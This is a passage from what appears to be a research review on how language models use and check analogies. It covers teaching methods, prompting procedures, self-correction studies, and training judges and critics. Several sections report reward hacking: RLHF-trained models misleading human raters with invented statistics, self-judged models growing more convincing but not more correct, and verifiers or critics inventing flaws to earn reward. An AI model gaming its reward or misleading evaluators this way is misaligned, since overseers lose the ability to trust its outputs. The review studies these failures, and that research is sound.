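A teacher can also keep an imperfect analogy and explain its limits. Gray and Holyoak, in *Teaching by Analogy* (2021), discuss the common comparison between a cell and a restaurant kitchen. Kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, but Gray and Holyoak think the comparison is still valuable if the teacher knows where it falls short.

The education researchers Shawn Glynn, Reinders Duit and Rodney Thiele built this into a method called Teaching-With-Analogies. CSUN's *Teaching with Analogies*, a guide from California State University, Northridge, lists its six steps:

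1. Introduce the target.
2. Review the source.
3. Identify the relevant features of both.
4. Map the similarities.
5. Indicate where the analogy breaks down.
6. Draw conclusions.

The guide's example compares a pulsar, a spinning star that sends out a narrow beam of radio waves, to a lighthouse. An astronomer detects regular pulses for the same reason that a sailor sees regular flashes. In the fifth step, the teacher explains that a pulsar may spin 30 times a second, that it sends out mainly radio waves instead of visible light, and that its beam can be at various angles to its axis of rotation, while a lighthouse beam is always at right angles to its axis.

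None of these differences affects the main lesson that a steady beam looks like a series of pulses when its source rotates. But the angle matters if a student takes the analogy further. A lighthouse beam sweeps out a flat disc, so the student might conclude that only observers level with the star's equator can detect a pulsar. The guide lists the differences without linking them to conclusions like this one. A teacher or a model could complete the fifth step by listing only harmless differences.

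Teachers also tend to leave steps out. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* describes a method called the FAR guide (for focus, action and reflection). Its designers had noticed that even experienced teachers forgot parts of earlier methods during live lessons, so they moved most of the work to before class. During the lesson, the teacher mainly discusses how the two things are alike and where the analogy breaks down. The physics teacher in China accepted most of a six-step model of teaching by analogy, but disagreed with pointing out differences when first introducing a concept.

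A good way to test whether the fifth step prevents misunderstandings is to teach two groups the same analogy and explain its limits to only one. None of the studies described here did that. The University of Akron's *Using Analogies*, a guide for schoolteachers, says that research on classroom analogies tends to be qualitative, and that a better grasp of a concept may not show up in multiple-choice scores.

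Older evidence suggests that warning people about an analogy's limits is not enough. In open-ended discussions with medical students, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) found many errors that they traced to a single analogy (*Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*). They report that such errors appear even when teachers and textbooks stress that the analogy is inadequate, and that over time students forget the warning but remember the analogy.

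Teachers often compare blood vessels to household pipes, and this example shows why a warning can fail. Pipes are rigid and the water pressure in them is steady, so what opposes the flow is mainly resistance, which depends mostly on the pipe's width. Blood vessels stretch, and the heart has to accelerate the blood again with every beat. Both effects also oppose the flow. Students tended to ignore them or treat them as resistance, for instance by reasoning that stretchiness matters only because it changes a vessel's width.

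These students already knew that blood vessels are flexible, so "unlike pipes, blood vessels can stretch" would have told them nothing new. They needed to hear which of their conclusions depended on the pipes being rigid. Readers have the same need when a model mentions a critical difference without explaining what follows from it.

Spiro and colleagues sort the errors into eight types:

| How the analogy misleads | Example from medicine |
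|---|---|
| A known difference has consequences that students overlook | Pipes are rigid, so students explain all opposition to blood flow as resistance |
| The source lacks something important | Water pressure in a house is steady, so students leave out the effect of the heartbeat |
| Students add a feature that the target lacks | A single muscle fibre weakens when overstretched, so students think an overfilled heart does too |
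| Students carry over the wrong value | Skeletal muscle always works at full activation, so students forget that activation varies in heart muscle |
| The source matches the appearance but not the cause | A failing heart looks like a saggy balloon, so students think stretching made it fail |
| The comparison is at the wrong level of detail | Soap bubbles help to explain the lungs only if students look closely at the bubble's wall |
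| A technical term has an everyday meaning | "Compliance" means stretchiness, but students picture vessels surrendering or obeying orders |
| Loose wording suggests the wrong picture | Teachers call the phase between heartbeats "run-off", so students miss that the arteries are still pushing blood along |

Their remedy is to add more analogies, each chosen to correct the one before. Students often learn that a muscle fibre contracts like a rowing crew, with tiny arms pulling like oars. This conveys the anatomy well, but crews row in one direction, while the arms in a muscle pull towards the middle. So the teacher first splits the crew into two halves that row towards each other.

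Oars slip through water, whereas the arms attach to something and pull it. A turnbuckle, a device that draws two rods together when someone turns it, adds the idea of attaching and pulling, and shows that the shortening has a limit. Chinese finger cuffs, the woven tubes that tighten when you pull, show that stretching has a limit too. The last analogy adds a person who calls out which rowers should pull, because the arms don't all work at once. The student keeps the useful part of each analogy and learns when to use it.

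Spiro and colleagues had only informal evidence that this remedy worked and had not yet finished any formal experiments on it. They also didn't compare students who had heard warnings with students who hadn't, so warnings may still prevent some errors.

The remedy would also be risky with a model that often gets analogies wrong. GPT-4o got 53% of its analogies right in the Chinese study. If its mistakes were independent of each other, all four analogies in a set of four would be right only about 8% of the time (0.53⁴).

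### Choosing an analogy for a business decision

Managers usually want analogies to help them make decisions. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* gives the example of a drone manufacturer considering renting out its drones by the flight hour. Rolls-Royce, which keeps ownership of its jet engines and charges airlines for the hours they use, is a better comparison than selling razors cheaply and making money on the blades. The razor comparison comes to mind first because both businesses bring in repeated payments, but a razor company profits from blades, while the drone company would have to pay for maintenance and spare parts itself.

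To test how well people and models make such choices, the researchers gave 199 business school students and eight language models two stories, followed by one of two business problems. In one story, a doctor destroys a tumour without harming the tissue around it by aiming several weak rays at it from different directions. One of the problems, about a factory's supplies, can be solved in a similar way, by splitting something up and bringing it back together. The other story, about dolphins, illustrates *survivorship bias*, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be seen. Solving the other problem, about a staff training programme, depends on recognising this bias.

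Each story therefore helped with one problem and was a distraction for the other. Some participants also got a hint that one of the stories might be useful, without being told which. Each model went through every combination of problem and hint 16 times, for 512 trials in total.

The researchers measured *precision*, the share of the analogies participants used that were right, and *recall*, the share of the right analogies that participants used. Without a hint, the students used a story 20 times and chose the right one 16 of those times, but they missed 91 of the 107 chances to use the right one. With a hint, their precision was 0.70 to 0.75 and their recall was 0.20 to 0.40.

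Most models did the opposite. Without a hint, their precision was usually close to zero. With one, all but the smallest model reached a recall of about 1, but they also used the wrong story more often than people did. Perfect recall is easy to get, because a model that used both stories every time would have it, with a precision of 0.5. The three reasoning models had higher precision than that, up to about 0.9. They also solved 60% to 100% of the problems after a hint, while the students solved 9% of the factory problems and 37% of the training problems.

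The mistakes also differed. On the training problem, surface resemblance often misled students and most of the simpler models. They went from the doctor's "targeted beams" to "targeted training programmes", which have little in common beyond the word "targeted". The reasoning models were more likely to build a false parallel in the structure. They argued that since the doctor splits one strong ray into several weak ones, the company should split its single training programme into a different one for each department. This argument is coherent and sounds like professional advice, but it doesn't account for the survivorship bias. A manager would probably find it harder to reject than the play on "targeted".

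The researchers suspect that the hint caused some of these errors, because the models treated it as an instruction to produce an analogy. A manager who asks a model "What is this like?" may also be instructing it to produce one.

The scoring was strict, since only one story counted as right for each problem and GPT-5 graded solutions by how closely they followed that story's logic. Separate training for each department might be good advice for other reasons. The models are also old, and the reasoning models were already approaching human precision.

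The students and the models worked separately, so the study doesn't show what managers do with a bad analogy from a model. The researchers suggest letting models propose analogies and people choose between them, but didn't test this. They leave to future research whether flagging possible mismatches would make managers more critical of the analogies they receive.

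## Getting a model to check its analogies without further training

People who don't know where an analogy breaks down can't ask about it, so it would help if the model checked without their asking. The easiest way to get it to do this is to change the prompt. The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, mainly on other kinds of argument, but apparently nobody has tested them all together.

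### A procedure for the prompt

Suppose a model has drafted an answer that compares parameterised queries to a stronger lock. It is prompted to do five things before it replies. The italics show what it should write for the database example.

1. State the conclusion without the comparison. *Parameterised queries make SQL injection rarer but can't end it.*
2. Say what makes that conclusion true of the source. *A lock withstands only so much force or skill, and some burglars have more.*
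3. Turn that reason into a question about the target that doesn't mention the source, and answer it. *Can any text, passed as a bound value, make the database run it as code? No, because the database treats a bound value purely as data.*
4. Look for one case where the likeness holds but the conclusion is false. If there isn't one, say so. *A clerk who copies whatever visitors write into the "name" column of a ledger also faces people who keep trying, but nothing they write makes the clerk do anything else.*
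5. Keep, narrow or drop the conclusion, and say which cases it covers. *Parameterised queries stop injection through every value the programmer binds. They can't bind table or column names, so the program should pick those from a fixed list.*

The question about the target has to avoid lock terms. Asking "Can a skilled attacker pick a parameterised query?" can lead the model to apply the lock analogy again.

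The same prompt should leave a sound analogy alone. If the draft compares escaping to a lock, the model has to check whether any text can get past the escaping and change the command. Some text may, so the model keeps its conclusion. It might well produce the clerk example again, but that example shows only that a defence can face persistent intruders without being partial. Whether escaping is partial depends on the facts about escaping, so a counterexample shouldn't overturn the conclusion by itself.

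Several of these steps respond to failures described earlier. The small models that Lee and colleagues studied sometimes had the right relation but didn't apply it, so the prompt tells the model to write the relation down and then apply it. The last step tells the model to revisit its conclusion because Claude Opus 4 noted the fact that defeats the Aunt Dahlia critique but didn't act on it. The prompt asks for only one counterexample, and allows "none" as an answer, because people rejected most of the counterexamples they rated in the Counterexample Game.

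None of these methods gives a model knowledge it lacks, so a model that can look things up should do so when it answers the question about the target.

### Counterarguments, explanations and goals

The nearest published test of such a prompt comes from research on fallacies. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, use the example "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks." Their method has four stages:

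1. A model writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of its reasoning and a statement of its goal.
2. The model turns each of these into a question about the text.
3. A model classifies the fallacy three times, using one question each time, and the program records how confident it was.
4. The model classifies the text once more, with all three questions in the prompt and a note ranking them by confidence.

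Here are GPT-4's results on five collections of texts. The score is macro-F1, which averages F1 over the types of fallacy so that rare types count as much as common ones.

| Texts | Plain prompt | Three ranked questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political news | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Educational examples | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| General dialogues | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Covid-19 posts and news | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
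| Climate news | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The abstract quotes the gain of 0.60, but the median of the five gains is 0.33, and the method made almost no difference on political news, by far the largest collection. The Covid-19 result probably rests on very few texts. All of GPT-4's accuracy figures there are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that its score rose from 5 correct out of 14 to 12.

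Explanation questions worked best overall and did particularly well on false analogies. Counterargument questions were the weakest, and with GPT-3.5 they left the score unchanged on two of the five collections. This ranking fits the theories of analogy, which treat the reason behind the conclusion as more important than any list of objections, and suggests that the proposed procedure should rely more on the mechanism than on the counterexample.

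Turning the explanation into a question also helped. On climate news, GPT-3.5 scored 0.13 with the plain prompt, 0.12 with the explanation added as a statement, and 0.65 with a question based on the explanation added instead.

The questions sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. One text asks why anybody would lend money to a person who seems to be out of work. GPT-4 correctly classified it as a personal attack without the questions, but switched to "faulty generalization" when given any of the three. The counterargument question asked how to combat a stereotype about people's appearance, which has little to do with identifying the fallacy.

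A bigger problem for checking analogies is that the prompts tell the model that the text contains a fallacy. The final prompt begins "Given a sentence with a logical fallacy", which strongly encourages the model to report a fallacy even when the analogy is sound. Four of the five collections include some texts without a fallacy, but a score averaged over all the types doesn't show how often the prompts led GPT-4 to report a fallacy where there was none. A prompt for checking analogies should say that the analogy may be sound.

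### Asking critical questions

Generating Walton's critical questions has also become a task for language models. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, illustrate it with an argument from analogy in which someone who skipped sunscreen yesterday without harm concludes that a friend can skip it today. Good questions here are whether today's weather will be similar, whether the friend will spend as long in the sun, and whether their skin is alike, because each of these affects sunburn. "Is this a fair comparison?" would count as invalid under the labelling rules because it could be asked about any text.

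The researchers collected 220 real contributions to debates and about 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid. Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test texts. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged just under 57% useful questions. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the scoring counted any question it couldn't match to a labelled one as not useful. About half the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, one of which asks what evidence the speaker provides for a claim.

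Models were much worse at identifying which questions were useful. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri had models label questions directly, no model's agreement with human labels exceeded 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.57 when it only had to match new questions to ones that people had already labelled. A model that raises five objections to its own analogy may therefore be bad at identifying which of them matter.

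Results were somewhat better in a competition the same year. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) compares the systems of 13 teams on those 34 texts. The winning system produced 69 useful questions out of 102 (67.6%), while the better of the organisers' two simple baselines scored 52.9%.

In *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), the winning team had GPT-4o write eight candidate questions, half of them tied to Walton's argument schemes, and then choose the best three. For the second step, the team prompted GPT-4o to act as "a very strict critical and sceptical judge" and gave it the templates of critical questions for the argument's scheme.

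Every team that added a step for selecting questions reported an improvement, which is surprising if models can't recognise a useful question. Choosing three questions out of eight may be easier than judging each one, because the model only has to compare them. Judging whether a question is good enough requires a standard, and several teams found that their classifiers labelled most questions useful. For analogies, this suggests having the model list a few differences and choose the one that matters most. It would still need to decide whether that difference is critical, which the question about the target is supposed to settle.

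Three of the four best teams said Walton's templates helped, but two others saw too little gain to keep them, and one of those two found that its questions became formulaic. To avoid this, the winners used the templates for only half their candidates. The five-step procedure carries the same risk, since a model could fill in every line with something bland.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri leave it to future work to test whether asking critical questions improves a model's own reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Its protocol classifies a model's moral argument by kind, prompts the model with the critical questions for that kind, and scores the replies. A model that chose to argue by analogy with a lock would then have to answer the critical questions for analogies.

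### Worked examples

Instructions can also come with examples of the task done well. Cooper and colleagues found that examples in the prompt could make models reason much more thoroughly about critiques and avoid some, but not all, of their worst mistakes. They give no figures for the improvement.

Examples had less consistent effects in the critical-questions competition. They helped three teams, two of which searched for a similar debate text each time and used its questions as the examples. Another team's results got worse whenever it added examples, and Calvo Figueras and colleagues suspect that the longer prompts confused that team's smaller models. The same team found that explaining what makes a question *not* useful worked better than describing useful ones.

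A prompt for checking analogies could apply that finding by showing some bad objections along with the good ones. It might include "locks are made of metal" with a note that this doesn't affect the conclusion. The examples should also end in different ways, because if the model drops its conclusion in all of them, it may learn to do so every time. The bound value, the table name and escaping would give three different outcomes on nearly the same subject, although a model later tested on databases could just copy them.

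### Does longer reasoning help?

The procedure makes a model write more before it answers. Studies of whether that helps appear to disagree:

| Study and measure | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, analysing one legal distinction (accuracy) | Qwen3-235B | 30% | 79% |
| Zhang and colleagues, finding all significant distinctions (accuracy) | Qwen3-235B | 0% | 34% |
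| Cooper and colleagues, ranking critiques (error, so lower is better) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Cooper and colleagues, ranking critiques (error) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, ranking critiques (error) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, ranking critiques (error) | Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.108 | 0.100 |

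In the 2025 study of critiques, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. No change was larger than 0.015, and the margin of error on each score was about 0.02.

Much of the conflict comes from "less reasoning" meaning different things. Claude Opus 4 wrote several paragraphs of analysis about Aunt Dahlia before giving its scores, so the 2025 comparison seems to have been between some reasoning and more reasoning. In the 2026 experiment, the models gave a number straight away in one condition and reasoned first in the other. Going from no reasoning to some could easily matter more than going from some to more. The two conditions for Opus 4.8 also used different prompts and averaged different numbers of samples, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement.

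The kind of task matters too. Analysing a legal distinction means following fixed rules through a diagram, and a model that answers at once has nowhere to keep track of the steps. Judging a critique often depends on seeing one decisive point, and a model that has already missed it can reason at length in support of its mistake. Cooper and colleagues offer the related explanation that extended reasoning, which developers train mainly on mathematics and programming, may not transfer to philosophy. The legal result also partly reflects training, since the two versions of Qwen3-235B were trained separately.

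Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5 reasoned for longer on the distinctions it got wrong, using an average of 4,456 tokens, compared with 3,081 on those it got right. They suggest that models overthink, but the two averages come from different questions, and harder questions probably take longer and go wrong more often. To show that the extra reasoning did harm, the researchers would have to give GPT-5 the same questions with different limits on how much it could write.

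In the critical-questions competition, step-by-step prompting brought only small gains, and reasoning models didn't write a larger share of useful questions than ordinary ones. On the Reddit jokes described earlier, they raised more false alarms. Together, the studies support letting a model work through a specific question, such as whether any text can make a bound value run as code. They give much less reason to expect that telling it to "think harder about whether this analogy is good" will help.

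### Can a model find faults in its own text?

The procedure so far depends on a model being able to criticise what it has just written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reports that when early studies had models comment on their own answers and then revise them, the comments were poor unless someone told the model which answers were right. It adds that later studies attributed this to models failing to detect errors or to locate them. Other research found that after a model has stated something false, its next words tend to fit the falsehood. A model that has written "like a stronger lock" may then continue as though it had established that the fix is partial.

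To find out whether models can't detect such errors or just don't act on them, Tsui planted the same error in two places. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model politely corrects this. In the other, "The answer is 3" appears as the model's own reply, and in Tsui's illustration the model stops there rather than continuing.

He measures the gap as a *blind spot*:

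blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors attributed to users would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The tests covered arithmetic, longer mathematical solutions and some logic problems, but no analogies.

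Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models evidently could correct many of these mistakes but needed a cue to start. But the items behind these scores all contained an error, so they can't show how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Adding it after a sound analogy may lead the model to look for a flaw until it finds one.

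Planted errors are also easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or the errors may have looked just as convincing when attributed to the user. A model's own bad analogy is a natural error, so presenting it as someone else's probably won't help much.

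Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the more practical idea of starting a new conversation. He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code, technical documents and scripts for presentations, and had a model review them in four ways:

| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, two reviews | 21.7% |
| Separate helper that knows the background | 23.8% |
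| Fresh conversation that sees only the work | 28.6% |

The repeated review was the only method that the fresh conversation clearly beat. The fresh conversation's lead over a single review in the same conversation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper reported a clearer advantage, but that result came from the first of three runs.

These results seem to conflict with the large blind spot in Tsui's experiment, probably because Song's reviewers were all told to look for errors, while Tsui's models were continuing their own replies. Once the prompt asks for a check, much of a model's disadvantage in reviewing its own text may disappear, as it did with "Wait". *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds that the fresh reviewer saw neither the earlier conversation nor the original request. Hiding the request could make an analogy harder to check, since the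 reviewer needs to know what the comparison was meant to show.

It seems sensible to stop after one check and one revision. In a follow-up experiment described in the same paper, a second round of review increased false positives by 62% and made the overall result worse. The proposed explanation is that the model builds on its own false confidence instead of gaining a new point of view.

A model may also rate text that resembles its own too highly, which researchers call *self-preference*. Rated critiques provide suggestive evidence of this. Among nearly worthless critiques, the untrained Qwen judge gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by models (about 17 of 58) but only 10% of those written by people (about 4 of 42). Qwen hadn't necessarily written any of them, so it might favor fluent, confident prose in general. The model-written critiques may also be unusually deceptive, since some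 are in the dataset because other judges disagreed about them.

A different model should help check an analogy if it makes different mistakes. But models learn from much of the same text, so they could all accept the lock comparison. In the critical-questions competition, one team combined questions from three open models and came third, behind two teams that used only OpenAI models. Another team had two models debate whether a question was useful while a third picked the winner. This worked less well than asking one model, because the debating models mixed up their sides.

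A reviewer's ability may matter more than its independence. When both models reasoned first, Claude Opus 4.8 made about half the ranking error of the untrained Qwen judge, so a review by Opus would probably help Qwen more than a review by Qwen would help Opus.

A program could send a second model, or a fresh copy of the first, only the question "Can any text, passed as a bound value, make the database run it as code?" without the analogy, and return the answer to the original model. The second model would then only have to know about databases, and the comparison to a lock couldn't mislead it. But the original model would still choose the question. If it has misunderstood why locks fail, it will ask the wrong question, and even a correct answer won't help it check the analogy.

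## Rewarding analogy-checking in training

A prompt affects a model only while the prompt is in its context, and it can't improve the model's judgement. Training might, but a model learns whatever earns the reward, and an ordinary reward may be higher for the lock argument than for a correct explanation.

### Why ordinary training can reward the mistake

The lock argument is short, modest and easy to picture, so a rater who knows little about databases could well prefer it to an accurate explanation of bound values. A reward model trained on such ratings would then score similar answers higher.

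Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. One small model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes for each program. After training, they accepted wrong outputs much more often:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
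|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its causal fallacies became harder to spot.

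In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the stories, so it couldn't tell which answers were right. The model in training saw only the opening of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When the researchers reran the chat-preference version with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. Reward hacking was also absent when they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, although that model learned very little.

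They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, and they accept that human feedback can reward misleading people. Still, the 2024 figures are poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training. A reward model without information about how databases treat bound values is in much the same position as one without access to the story, because it can only score how good the comparison sounds. Giving it the relevant facts might prevent much of the damage.

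Even a judge with all the necessary information may not use it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics and used the model's own verdicts as the reward. The models had to answer without writing out their working, which kept accuracy low. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all of them agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

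Telling the judge to recompute the answer didn't help, and it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the given one, that figure fell to 1.2%. When this version of the judge supplied the reward, its false acceptances stayed at zero throughout training.

The problem is also smaller when the model is usually right. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and the gap was about 9 to 13 points when the models wrote out their working. For the lock argument, Zhou's remedy would have the judge first decide whether any text can make a bound value run as code, and then consider the comparison. Checking the result would be harder than in mathematics, where a program can compare two numbers.

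In the closest published experiment to rewarding good arguments, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026). The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then compared every pair in both orders, and the arguments that won more comparisons earned more reward. Before training, the model was already a reasonable judge of arguments written by people, agreeing with human ratings 78.5% of the time when its verdict didn't depend on the order of the arguments.

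Here is how the model changed on tests it hadn't trained on:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had learned to sound decisive. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, "because" less often, and included fewer caveats. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the premise that takes the least effort to find, the one in the prompt. If the same thing happened with analogies, a model whose user compared a query to a lock would accept the comparison and state its conclusion more firmly. However, the researchers tested only one small model, which judged itself, and ran each version of the training only once. They don't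 know whether a separate, fixed judge would have had the same effect.

Training can also push models towards hedging. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) links preference training to "weasel words", empty rhetoric and unverified claims. Whether a model adds too many caveats or too few presumably depends on what its judge prefers, and it can do either without checking anything.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

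One response is to train a better judge. LMCA has expert scores for critiques, but few written explanations of how the experts reached them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* therefore trained Qwen 3.6-27B to give a score without writing out any reasoning.

The prompt asks for a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can read off the probability *p*ₖ of each digit *k* and take the average:

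rating = Σ *k* · *p*ₖ

If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, its rating is 7.4. The result is the same every time, and it takes one step instead of several long answers.

Training the average to match the expert's score would leave a loophole. Suppose the expert's score corresponds to 2 on this scale. A model that gives 0 a probability of 7/9 and 9 a probability of 2/9 has an average of exactly 2, although it considers the critique either worthless or superb. To avoid this, the training target is a small bell curve (a *Gaussian*) centred on the expert's score μ:

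*q*ₖ ∝ exp(−(*k* − μ)² / 2σ²)

loss = −Σ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here σ sets the width of the curve, and the target probabilities *q*ₖ add up to 1. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the target gives 2 a probability of about 40%, 1 and 3 about 24% each, and 0 and 4 about 5% each. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these. A rating of 3 then adds little to the loss, which is sensible because experts aren't certain to within one digit either. The model that splits its probability between 0 and 9 gets a high loss.

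The training used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The weights are stored in large grids of numbers. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, a correction of rank 16 is the product of two thin grids, 5,000 by 16 and 16 by 5,000. Training therefore adjusts 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million, which suits a dataset of a few hundred critiques.

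The researchers divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways, and the trained judge beat the untrained one on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. These runs went through the training data three times. On one of the five splits, the researchers also tried twelve passes, and the ranking error fell much further:

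| Language of the test critiques | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The researchers set aside some critiques to monitor progress, so the longer run achieved this gain with 262 critiques instead of 343. The size of the gain is uncertain because this was a single run on a single split, but the main results probably understate what the method can do.

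Qwen improved mostly at recognising bad critiques. Before training, it gave the nearly worthless ones an average score of 0.72 if a model had written them and 0.62 if a person had. After training, it no longer gave any of the model-written ones 0.9 or more.

LMCA's model-written critiques include many that judges disagreed about, so ordinary bad critiques might fool Qwen less often, and training would then help less. Qwen could also have learned the shortcut of marking down anything that sounds model-written.

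To test for the shortcut, the researchers had the critiques reworded. The trained judge kept its advantage, and its ratings barely changed. This rules out memorised phrasing, but the judge could still be using a shortcut that doesn't depend on exact wording. For instance, it might have learned that critiques accusing an argument of "smuggling in" a premise are usually weak, without assessing whether a particular critique is.

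Translation into Mandarin gave mixed results. After three training passes, the judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. The longer run did well in Mandarin, but on a split where three passes had already helped, so it doesn't show that more training would improve the results on the two splits where the judge did worse.

As of August 2026, nobody had trained a model against this judge. The researchers call that the next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. Low error on existing critiques is only weak evidence of how accurately the judge would score text that another model had optimised to get high scores. The judge also scores only critiques, so it would have nothing to score when a model correctly offers no critique of a sound analogy.

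### Training models to write critiques

A judge can only score the objections a model raises, so researchers have also trained models to raise better ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people write critiques of summaries and trained OpenAI models to imitate those critiques. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

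The same models could also classify answers as flawed or not, and their critiques didn't clearly catch up with this ability as the models grew larger. Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models may detect flaws that they don't describe. If so, a model might detect that the lock comparison is wrong and still write nothing useful about it.

Imitation also requires somebody to write good critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, instead used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors planted a subtle bug in code that ChatGPT had written, described the bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned from their rankings. Since the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than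 paid human reviewers did, and critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse.

Researchers could plant critical differences in analogies the same way. Replacing "escaping" with "parameterised queries" in the lock comparison makes it fail at a known point, and the original can stay in the training set as the sound version, paired with the broken one.

Planted errors have drawbacks, though. McAleese and colleagues note that their planted bugs differed from the ones models make on their own. They also found that critics which invented more bugs caught more real ones, because a long list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. CriticGPT still invented problems and raised trivial ones far more often than people did. Rewarding a model only for the breaks it finds in analogies would encourage the same long lists.

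Researchers still train models to imitate critiques, a method now often called *critique fine-tuning*, as well as using reinforcement learning. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model tries to revise them. A critique enters the training data only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. The relevance check matters because a model can reach the right answer despite a vague or mistaken critique.

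Training critics with reinforcement learning has a similar problem. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that if the critic's task is to call an answer right or wrong, a random guess succeeds half the time, so the reward often goes to critiques with faulty reasons. *Critique-RL* (2025) deals with this partly by training critics in two stages, first to tell good answers from bad and then to give helpful feedback.

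The most thorough answer so far comes from work on mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They realised that the verifier could earn full reward for a bad proof by giving it the right score and inventing the problems. So they trained a checker to rate whether the problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The checker's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores were no less accurate.

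A model can correctly judge that an analogy breaks down but give a bad reason, such as "It breaks down because locks are made of metal." A reward for analogy-checking would need to test the reason separately from the verdict, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* does for proofs.

### Paying an opponent to find the flaw

In *debate* training, one copy of a model gives an answer, another copy attacks it, and a judge decides between them. The attacker gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the answer, so training encourages it to find flaws that the answerer has an incentive not to mention.

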